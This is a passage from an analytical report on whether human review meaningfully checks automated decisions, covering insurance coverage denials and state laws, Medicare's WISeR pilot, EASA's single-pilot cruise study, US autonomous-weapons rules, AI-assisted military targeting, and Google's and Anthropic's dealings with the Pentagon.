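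UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that staff use it "as a guide" to the help a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The most damaging allegation is that staff were given a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. The news site STAT reported that the goal was in internal documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, the margin would be less than five hours. If STAT's account is right, UnitedHealth's managers wanted almost no disagreement with the algorithm, and employees who were formally free to depart from its prediction would have missed a target by doing so.

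No court has decided whether that happened. A federal judge let some of the claims proceed in February 2025. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). According to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the parties were still arguing in August over which defences UnitedHealth could raise.

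### California's law and its successors

California passed Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024. Its sponsor, Josh Becker, said that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care, according to his office. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The phrase "other software tool" would cover PXDX whether or not it is an algorithm.

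Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may deny care. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The denial letter to the treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for the decision.

Insurers may still use software to sort requests, summarize records and recommend a denial. The software must consider the individual patient and cannot rely only on data about groups, and regulators may inspect it. Insurance staff who are not clinicians may approve requests. It is less clear whether software may approve them by itself, because one sentence in the rule reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician.

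California's law sets a maximum time for decisions before treatment, normally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum time for the clinician's review. Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. For a case like Cigna's, the California law's main addition is a list of things the clinician must consider, which a regulator can compare with the records the clinician opened.

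At least four other states have adopted similar rules for insurers, with important differences in wording:

| State | In force since | Rule on denials for medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a clinician must consider the individual case |
| Texas | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
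| Maryland | October 2025 | Software may not replace the clinician's role in the decision |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy because, as with Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions, a signature may be enough. Texas has the strictest wording because its definition of an automated system includes systems that only recommend a decision. Insurers there can still use software for administrative work and to detect fraud. Arizona regulates the doctor's conduct, so its rule applies equally whether the doctor uses advanced AI, a simple list or a nurse's note.

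All five laws have limited reach because federal law governs the health plans that large employers fund themselves and overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. A state law like California's would therefore do little for patients like those suing UnitedHealth. Federal guidance for Medicare Advantage resembles California's law, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024), but a federal agency can withdraw guidance more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

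Some federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Arizona's would be hard to challenge because it governs how doctors review a case.

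### Medicare's WISeR program

While states were restricting insurers, the federal government was bringing AI into traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed advance approval. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It covers selected treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, in six states, including Arizona and Texas. CMS argued that waste makes up about 25% of health care spending.

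GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, describes a Medicare review procedure. A doctor can ask a private technology company for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays. If the company refuses a request for approval, Medicare's usual contractor must deny the claim.

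Like the state laws, WISeR requires a human clinician to review every denial. Unusually, it also pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves. Hanson (2026) reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that nobody can appeal until the doctor has performed the treatment and submitted a claim. If the doctor won't risk working unpaid, there is no appeal and the company keeps its share.

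CMS also lowers a company's pay if its decisions are late or inaccurate, but only by 5–10%, according to records the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency. In the first three months, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, though CMS says companies should respond within 72 hours. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS shortly before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready.

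Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared the pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer of the steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments studied, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop also does not show the effect of AI alone, because extra paperwork can discourage doctors even when people do all the reviewing.

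Members of Congress have tried to stop the pilot. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted it for congressional review, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering a repeal, with Republicans opposed. A Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. Opponents will have another chance when the current funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

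### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

When asked whether AI is denying care, CMS and UnitedHealth can both answer that people make the decisions. Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks such answers can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

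He starts by arguing that governments write such rules because they want an algorithm's consistency but do not trust it to decide alone. They therefore allow it only if a person can correct it.

Green then argues that people cannot correct an algorithm's errors. They tend to defer to automated systems, which psychologists call automation bias, even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. In one study, London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Explaining a recommendation can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. When people overrule an algorithm, they often do it badly, as some judges did with risk scores. Green adds that the task is nearly impossible because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch the errors.

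If the human check is only a formality, it reassures the public without protecting anyone and shifts blame to the people doing the checking. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators rather than the decision to buy the software. Green concludes that a human check does not make an algorithm fit for use if it would be unfit without one. An agency should have to justify the algorithm in writing, present evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

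The evidence that reviewers defer to algorithms is strong, but it does not show that every reviewer fails. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also thinks some designs are promising, such as requiring people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. The claim that oversight rules reduce scrutiny rests on examples, and nobody has measured how much scrutiny the same algorithms would have faced without the rules.

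Cigna's case is partly a counterexample, because an oversight rule that people fail to follow can still give a court something to enforce. Regulators and patients could attack PXDX because the law expected a doctor to review each claim. Without that expectation, a review time of 1.2 seconds per claim would have been evidence of efficiency.

Requiring a clinician also makes denials more expensive, an effect missing from Green's argument, but only if the doctor has to spend time reading the file. In that case, an insurer will again find it cheaper to pay many small bills, even if the doctor is no better than the software at judging them.

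### What a signature can certify

Suppose that software recommends 400 denials a day and one doctor reviews them all. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the doctor has 72 seconds for each case, which is 60 times Cigna's reported average. In that time the doctor can read a short summary and notice an obvious mismatch, such as a denial that refers to the wrong knee, but can't read a long medical history or call the patient's own doctor. If the doctor spends ten minutes on each of 20 difficult cases, the other 380 get about 44 seconds each.

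When a doctor signs a denial after about a minute, the signature shows only that a licensed person saw the recommendation and found nothing wrong with it. A minute is too short to weigh the patient's history and circumstances, as California requires, unless they are very simple. If the software wrote the summary, the doctor may have no way to notice what it left out.

A minimum review time would limit how many denials each doctor could issue. At ten minutes per denial, 400 denials would take almost 67 hours, so the insurer would need more than eight doctors or would have to deny less. But a doctor can leave a file open without reading it, and some denials, such as those for duplicate requests, do not need ten minutes. The minimum should apply only to denials, since delaying approvals would hurt patients.

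Regulators could instead audit how often reviewers overrule the software. A rate near zero is a reason to investigate, but it could mean the software is good. A higher rate is weak evidence of careful review. Suppose 20 of the 400 recommended denials are wrong and the doctor, wanting to look independent, reverses 20 at random. The override rate will match the error rate, but on average the doctor will have corrected only one mistake. A better audit would have independent clinicians decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation, or insert recommended denials known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches.

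Making reviewers personally liable for careless denials would give them a reason to refuse an impossible caseload, and California's requirement to name the responsible clinician makes that person easier to identify. But reviewers don't choose the software, set the targets or decide how many colleagues to hire, so holding them alone liable would make them the scapegoats Green warns about. California's law also lets the regulator fine the health plan for each violation, which penalizes the organization that decides how much time its doctors have for each case.

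## Airline cockpits and the second pilot

An airliner has two pilots, who check each other as well as the autopilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says commercial flights in the EU need both pilots at the controls if the aircraft is a jet or has more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider relaxing this rule for part of each long flight. In June 2025, a study commissioned by EASA concluded that nobody could yet show this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

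### One pilot awake, one asleep

During cruise, the autopilot normally flies the aircraft. The pilots watch it, talk to air traffic control and deal with anything unexpected. The manufacturers proposed that one pilot do this alone while the other sleeps, and called this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Both pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing. A possible later step is an airliner with only one pilot for the whole flight.

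Airlines could save money on relief pilots if one pilot were allowed to fly alone during cruise. On the longest flights, they now carry three or four pilots so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. Suppose a flight has nine hours of cruise. Three pilots taking turns can each rest for three hours. If one pilot may fly alone, two pilots can each rest for up to four and a half hours, so the airline could argue that it no longer needs the third.

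The airline could save a relief pilot's salary only if regulators also changed the legal limits on working hours, which allow longer duty when a relief pilot is on board. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found no sign that regulators planned to change them. They therefore expected no savings at first, only the cost of new equipment, procedures and training.

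### The equivalent-safety test

Researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centres, who did much of the work, reviewed earlier research, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed thousands of pilots and ran experiments in two flight simulators. They then compared how a lone pilot and a normal crew would handle about 25 situations, such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger.

The test was whether having one pilot at the controls during cruise could be as safe as having two. This is a demanding standard because flying with two pilots is already extremely safe. A change could fail the test even if it added only a tiny risk and left flying safer than most other travel.

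Going through situations one by one also makes it easier to see what a lone pilot loses than what a crew might gain. The best safety argument for eMCO is that pilots who have slept will be more alert when they land. Zon and Roelen agreed that pilots would have more chances to sleep, but could not tell whether they would be less tired.

### When the lone pilot falls ill or falls asleep

In US accident data from the 1980s, 51 pilots on scheduled airlines became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely each time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot, according to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*. The comparison exaggerates the danger of solo cruise, since charter aircraft of the time had much less automation and an eMCO flight would have another pilot on board.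 But that pilot would be asleep, so something would have to detect the incapacitation and wake them.

Zon and Roelen used a human colleague as the standard for an alarm that detects pilot incapacitation. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice something was wrong when a colleague feigned subtle incapacitation. A flight attendant who checked the cockpit every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average to discover a collapsed pilot, and might miss one who was awake but confused. Cargo flights often have no flight attendants.

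Some automatic systems already check whether a pilot or driver is responsive. Boeing has one that shows a message when the pilots have not touched certain controls for a set time. Airbus worked on a similar system in the early 2000s, but EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* notes that a trial on 28 flights found control inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue. A healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long stretches of a cruise. Trains use a "dead man's" device that the driver must keep operating, but in a 2003 accident at Waterfall, Australia, the incapacitated driver's foot kept the pedal down. Cameras and sensors can track eyes, heart rate or brain activity, but the report found none that could detect every kind of incapacitation.

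Fatigue is much more common than collapse. The survey of pilots, which ran in late 2023, received 6,645 complete responses. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a type of incapacitation or impairment they had seen, 39% mentioned fatigue, more than any other cause. Many said they had fallen asleep at the controls or seen a colleague do so.

The survey is good evidence that tired pilots are common but poor evidence of exact rates. It reached pilots partly through their unions, which oppose eMCO, and those with bad experiences had more reason to answer. Its figures imply that a pilot takes over from a totally incapacitated colleague once every 10,000 flight hours, more than a hundred times the rate of medical incapacitation in earlier research. Some respondents may have counted colleagues who were merely asleep, and a few reported enormous numbers.

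*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the first simulator experiment, which tested fatigue directly. Five crews came to an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning, after less than four hours' sleep on average. At 6:30 the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat and the captain flew alone. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. One said that a pilot left alone for so long might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken up.

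The experiment had no comparison crews with both pilots awake, so these captains might have been just as tired with a colleague awake beside them. They also could not have coffee or snacks, which pilots normally use to stay alert.

Medical rules also depend on the second pilot. Some pilots with health conditions may fly only with a qualified colleague, and pilots aged 60 to 64 may fly commercially only in a crew of two or more. EASA's report treats solo cruise as single-pilot flying, so current rules would exclude both groups from it. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) argues that regulators would need a new way to assess medical risk. Ries Simons, the commentary's first author, was a subcontractor on the EASA study, so the commentary is not fully independent support for it.

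### Waking the other pilot

People are often slow and confused after waking, a state researchers call sleep inertia. Earlier studies found that it can last up to 35 minutes. Dorothee Fischer told a workshop that none of the studies the team reviewed had tested pilots (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*). In the survey, about three-quarters of pilots said they had experienced sleep inertia in flight, and they estimated that it lasted 17 minutes on average.

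Airlines already let one pilot nap during cruise. EASA's guidance on this "controlled rest" limits the nap to 45 minutes, after which the pilot should not take control for another 20. The practice weakens the claim that a pilot must never be alone at the controls. But the manufacturers wanted planned solo segments of 120 to 150 minutes. A longer sleep leaves the returning pilot with more to catch up on and gives the lone pilot more time to become bored and drowsy.

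The length also makes toilet breaks a problem. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, but a lone pilot has to stay strapped in. Participants in the A320 experiment thought this might be harder to cope with than fatigue. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to someone who was still waking up.

The A320 experiment also tested how crews performed after a sudden awakening. In three of the five crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two crews, the first officer slept as planned, and the same fire broke out about 40 minutes after the solo segment ended.

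| Average time from the start of the fire | First officer just woken (3 crews) | First officer awake for longer (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the engine's fire button | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| Releasing the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Clearing the fire warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

Sleep inertia did not noticeably slow the urgent steps. The last step, which is not urgent, took longer, mainly because of one crew. This is the study's most encouraging result for eMCO, but it has several weaknesses. One of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to act and left the work to the captain. The researchers recorded the sleep of only two of the three, and both had woken from light sleep, which causes less grogginess than deep sleep. Sleep inertia also tends to harm accuracy more than speed, and there were too few crews to analyse how well the crews made decisions.

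Fischer and colleagues wanted ten crews, each flying both versions. After ten months of advertising they had only five, so each crew could fly only one version, and there were too few crews for statistical tests.

Some emergencies may leave a sleeping pilot too little time to respond. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people without supplemental oxygen can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask. Zon and Roelen could not say whether this was feasible.

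### Decisions without a cross-check

The second experiment looked at decisions. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two flights each in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. A passenger became seriously ill on one flight, and two hydraulic systems failed on the other. This time the first officer flew alone. The captain waited awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar, returned about two minutes after the first officer called, and was supposed to take no part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

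In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer chose a new airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover. Crews later corrected four of those choices. One first officer had picked an airport that was closed, and noticed only while explaining the decision to the captain. Evidently, having to explain a decision to a second pilot can be enough to reveal a mistake.

Waiting for the captain also had a drawback. One first officer with a hydraulic failure flew on toward Iceland until the captain could take part, leaving airports in the British Isles farther behind. The captains also found it hard to wait, and in 11 of the 18 flights they did not fully keep to the 15-minute rule. Many pilots called the rule artificial. A safety case that relies on a captain sitting quietly through an emergency is therefore weak.

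The lone pilots did well at tasks with a clear checklist. All nine switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, though one accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only when another warning appeared. Three rated their mental workload close to the limit. Several crews said that the A350's automation had made the failures easy to handle and that they would have been much harder in an older aircraft.

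It is hard to know how many of the mistakes came from flying alone, because no crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots at the controls throughout, and because on today's flights some first officers already decide to divert without waking the captain. Three crews planned their landing without counting on reverse thrust and flew about an hour farther to reach a longer runway, but by then both pilots could discuss the decision.

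The simulator also could not reproduce the social pressure against waking a superior. Participants worried that a first officer might wait too long for fear of disturbing the captain without good reason. If airlines used eMCO to extend working hours, interrupting the captain's rest could also mean that the crew was no longer allowed to reach its destination, which would give the first officer a strong reason to let the captain sleep.

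### What the manufacturers had to prove

Zon and Roelen concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They expected solo cruise to make some things worse, such as the time needed to detect incapacitation, but did not claim to have shown that it would cause more accidents.

The assessment depended heavily on equipment that the researchers had not seen. The manufacturers said their aircraft would monitor the lone pilot, but did not explain how the monitoring systems worked or what they could detect. They also gave no details of the systems that would support briefings between the pilots. The researchers wrote that they could not estimate how effective the briefing systems would be, so these could not count in eMCO's favor. They did assume that the aircraft would have some existing functions, such as automatic emergency descents and manoeuvres to avoid other aircraft.

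The manufacturers may have been protecting trade secrets, or the systems may not have been ready. The burden of proof was on the manufacturers, so the missing evidence counted against their proposal. The Dutch government's secrecy about SyRI had similarly counted against it.

If opponents had instead needed to prove that solo cruise was more dangerous, they would probably have failed, because the evidence was too weak to justify stopping it. The experiments involved five and nine crews and had no proper comparison group, and newly woken pilots tackled an engine fire almost as fast as the others.

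### The pilots' campaign

Pilots' unions on both sides of the Atlantic have campaigned to keep two pilots in the cockpit. The European Cockpit Association argues that aviation becomes less safe when economic gain is the main goal. After the study came out, the association's technical director, Juan-Carlos Lozano, said that the push for eMCO was "commercially driven" and did not address any gap in safety, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

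The unions also have an economic interest, since fewer pilots on each flight means fewer jobs for their members. They would have reason to oppose solo cruise even if it were safe, so their opposition alone is weak evidence of danger. But pilots know the work and share their passengers' risk of dying in a crash, and their specific claims can be checked. The researchers examined fatigue, incapacitation and the loss of cross-checks, and found real problems in all three areas.

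The study had some ties to the campaign. Lozano and Tanja Harter, the association's president when the study came out, took part in the workshop that Ferraiuolo recorded, though so did the manufacturers Embraer and Dassault and the airlines' trade association. The campaign may also have reduced the evidence the researchers could collect. Fischer and colleagues suggested that pilots were reluctant to volunteer partly because eMCO was politically sensitive, though they also blamed the location, the early start and the lack of pay. A shortage of volunteers helped the unions because the burden of proof was on the manufacturers.

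Pilots have advantages that most people affected by automation lack. They are organized, they have technical expertise, and regulators invite them to meetings. Welfare recipients in Australia had none of these when Robodebt began.

### Small jets and fully single-pilot flight

Many small aircraft fly with one pilot. Regulators have certified some light jets for this, including the Cessna Citation 525 and the Pilatus PC-24, if they carry specified equipment, but EU rules require a second pilot when a jet carries paying passengers. Regulators accept more risk in small aircraft partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

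In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, withdrew exemptions that had let a single pilot fly older Cessna Citation jets. Newer models certified for one pilot do not need an exemption.

Flying a large airliner with a single pilot would require much more automation than eMCO. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that if the only pilot collapsed, the aircraft would have to choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. An aircraft that can do all this hardly needs a pilot on a normal day, so the pilot would mostly watch for something unusual, which people do badly when bored.

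Someone on the ground could take the second pilot's place. But if each flight had its own ground pilot, the airline would save nothing. If one person looked after several flights, safety would depend on a secure radio link and on that person's ability to take over suddenly.

### EASA's smart cockpit

EASA accepted that equal safety could not be shown with current cockpits. It now plans to focus on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. In the longer term, it foresees a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and detect incapacitation. EASA will consider smaller crews only if this technology first proves useful on normal two-pilot flights.

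Dubois wrote in *Daily Memo*, an Aviation Week column, that the study marked a change of heart at the agency. EASA says the outcome matched its expectations, because it had always made clear that cockpits would need to change. Both descriptions are partly right. EASA had opened a formal project to write rules that would allow eMCO, and it has now given technology priority over those rules without rejecting the idea. The two-pilot requirement still legally prohibits solo cruise.

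Testing the technology with two pilots on board is a sensible way to get the missing evidence. Airlines could compare a drowsiness alarm with what the other pilot noticed, and a missed warning would do little harm. Sudden collapses are very rare, so they would provide far fewer tests. The plan also weakens the manufacturers' incentive, because for now they must sell the equipment to airlines that still pay both pilots.

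## Weapons and the decision to use force

EASA can require two pilots until manufacturers produce better evidence, with little loss to passengers, but an army that delays automation may have to fight an enemy that has already automated. Partly for that reason, the United States has never banned weapons that choose their own targets. Its main rule on them is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

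### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a human operator selects its targets, and autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself, even under human supervision. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. But a weapon that searches for any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target.

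The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow people to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In 2018 US diplomats told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that no single level of judgment suits every situation, and that a person can exercise judgment without controlling the weapon by hand. On this reading, a commander exercises judgment by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what, even if the weapon then selects each target on its own. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. It does not always require one on the loop either, since it also allows autonomous weapons without a supervising operator.

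The value of this advance judgment depends on the limits the commander sets. A commander who sends a drone to attack tanks in an area of five square kilometres for half an hour can check beforehand for friendly tanks and refugees, but nobody can do that for 500 square kilometres over the next two days. The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions, but it sets no maximum time or area.

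Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use in the field.

| Weapon | Who picks the individual target | Senior review |
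|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose | Operator | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches | Weapon | No |
| Supervised weapon that protects a deployed drone or uncrewed boat from enemy equipment | Weapon | No |
| Device that disables equipment without physical force | Weapon | No |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Weapon | Yes |
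| Autonomous weapon that targets people | Weapon | Yes |

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if one of the reviewing officials asks. The requirement for human judgment and the separate duty to check that a weapon is legal still apply, but the senior officials no longer verify that they have been met. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

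The rule has other gaps. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the rule does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or cover law enforcement or border control. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for leaving the language on human judgment as ambiguous as it was in 2012. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change".

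The department can rewrite the directive on its own, though a 2023 law requires it to tell Congress within 30 days. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the senior review into statute and require weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The military would have to keep records of how weapons selected targets and a central database of failures and near misses. The bill would also prohibit AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

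The draft's requirement that weapons allow for supervision would be stricter than the directive, but such weapons could still operate with nobody watching. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes language that Senator Mark Kelly added to keep humans in authority over lethal force. It is easier to legislate responsibility than control, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody had time to stop.

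### Jamming, missile defence and the new command

The war in Ukraine has given armies a practical reason to remove the operator. Most small attack drones there send video by radio to a pilot, who steers them into the target. Both sides jam the signal, and a drone often loses it in the last few hundred metres, when it is flying low. If the pilot has already marked a vehicle on the screen, software can follow its image and steer the drone after the signal is lost.

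Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would therefore need about 125 to 143 drones for 100 hits, instead of 500 to 1,000.

Such a drone is still semi-autonomous under the American definition, because the pilot chose the target. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. If a drone loses its signal before the pilot has marked a target, it must abandon the attack or find a target by itself. Engineers who have built software that can follow a vehicle have already done much of the work needed to make it find one.

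Both armies also fly drones that do not need this step, even under jamming. These drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Militaries have less choice about whether to automate missile defence. If a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 67 seconds before it arrives. If ten missiles arrive together, an operator who had to approve each shot would have less than seven seconds for each, and the ship would need some of that time to fire. Navies have for decades used guns that can shoot down missiles automatically, and the directive exempts such systems from senior review if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment.

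The exemption is reasonable, but human supervision has failed here too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The operators could have stopped the engagements, but they had little time and their display showed a threat.

On 30 September 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

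Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but the memo's signatories wrote that if it did not legislate, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary". None of this changes Directive 3000.09, and many of the command's drones may have human pilots. But giving each drone its own pilot is expensive in a force that wants huge numbers of drones, and a command that must field weapons fast to succeed will have reasons to ask for waivers.

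### What approval means in Gaza and Iran

Software that recommends targets falls outside most of these rules, because a person decides whether to attack. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call described in April 2024, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10% were wrong. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

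If those figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. The software would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake, and checking that a target was male would have caught few of these errors. The officers were formally in the loop, but their oversight would have been nominal because they had no time to learn anything the software had not already taken into account.

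The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It acknowledges using another system, the Gospel, to help produce targets. The dispute is over Lavender's role and the quality of the human checks, which only the military's own records could settle.

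The United States used AI in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The military confirmed this and said that humans made the final decisions, Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. US Central Command said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams worked at once and planners had prepared many of the targets in advance.

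On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry had blamed outdated information about the site. Critics have linked the strike to the Pentagon's use of AI, but an outdated database entry can mislead a human planner just as easily, as well as the officer who approves the strike if that officer sees only the same entry.

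In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But more time would not have saved the school unless someone had also looked at a recent picture of it.

### Google and Project Maven

Suppliers can refuse too. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and some resigned. On 1 June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

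A week later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Under them, Google would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, while Google's annual revenue was more than $110 billion. Internal emails had forecast much larger sums later, but the employees mattered more than the money because Google was competing for a small number of AI researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. After Google left, Palantir, a data company with no such objection, took on much of the work, and US forces now use its Maven software widely.

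Google needed nobody's permission to drop the weapons pledge, and did so in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In an accompanying post, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight", which is as open to interpretation as the phrase in Directive 3000.09. In December 2025, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

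### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over a narrower refusal. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

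That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In the terms used earlier, the limit on weapons is closer to a moratorium because a more reliable model could remove the objection, whereas better technology would make the surveillance problem worse.

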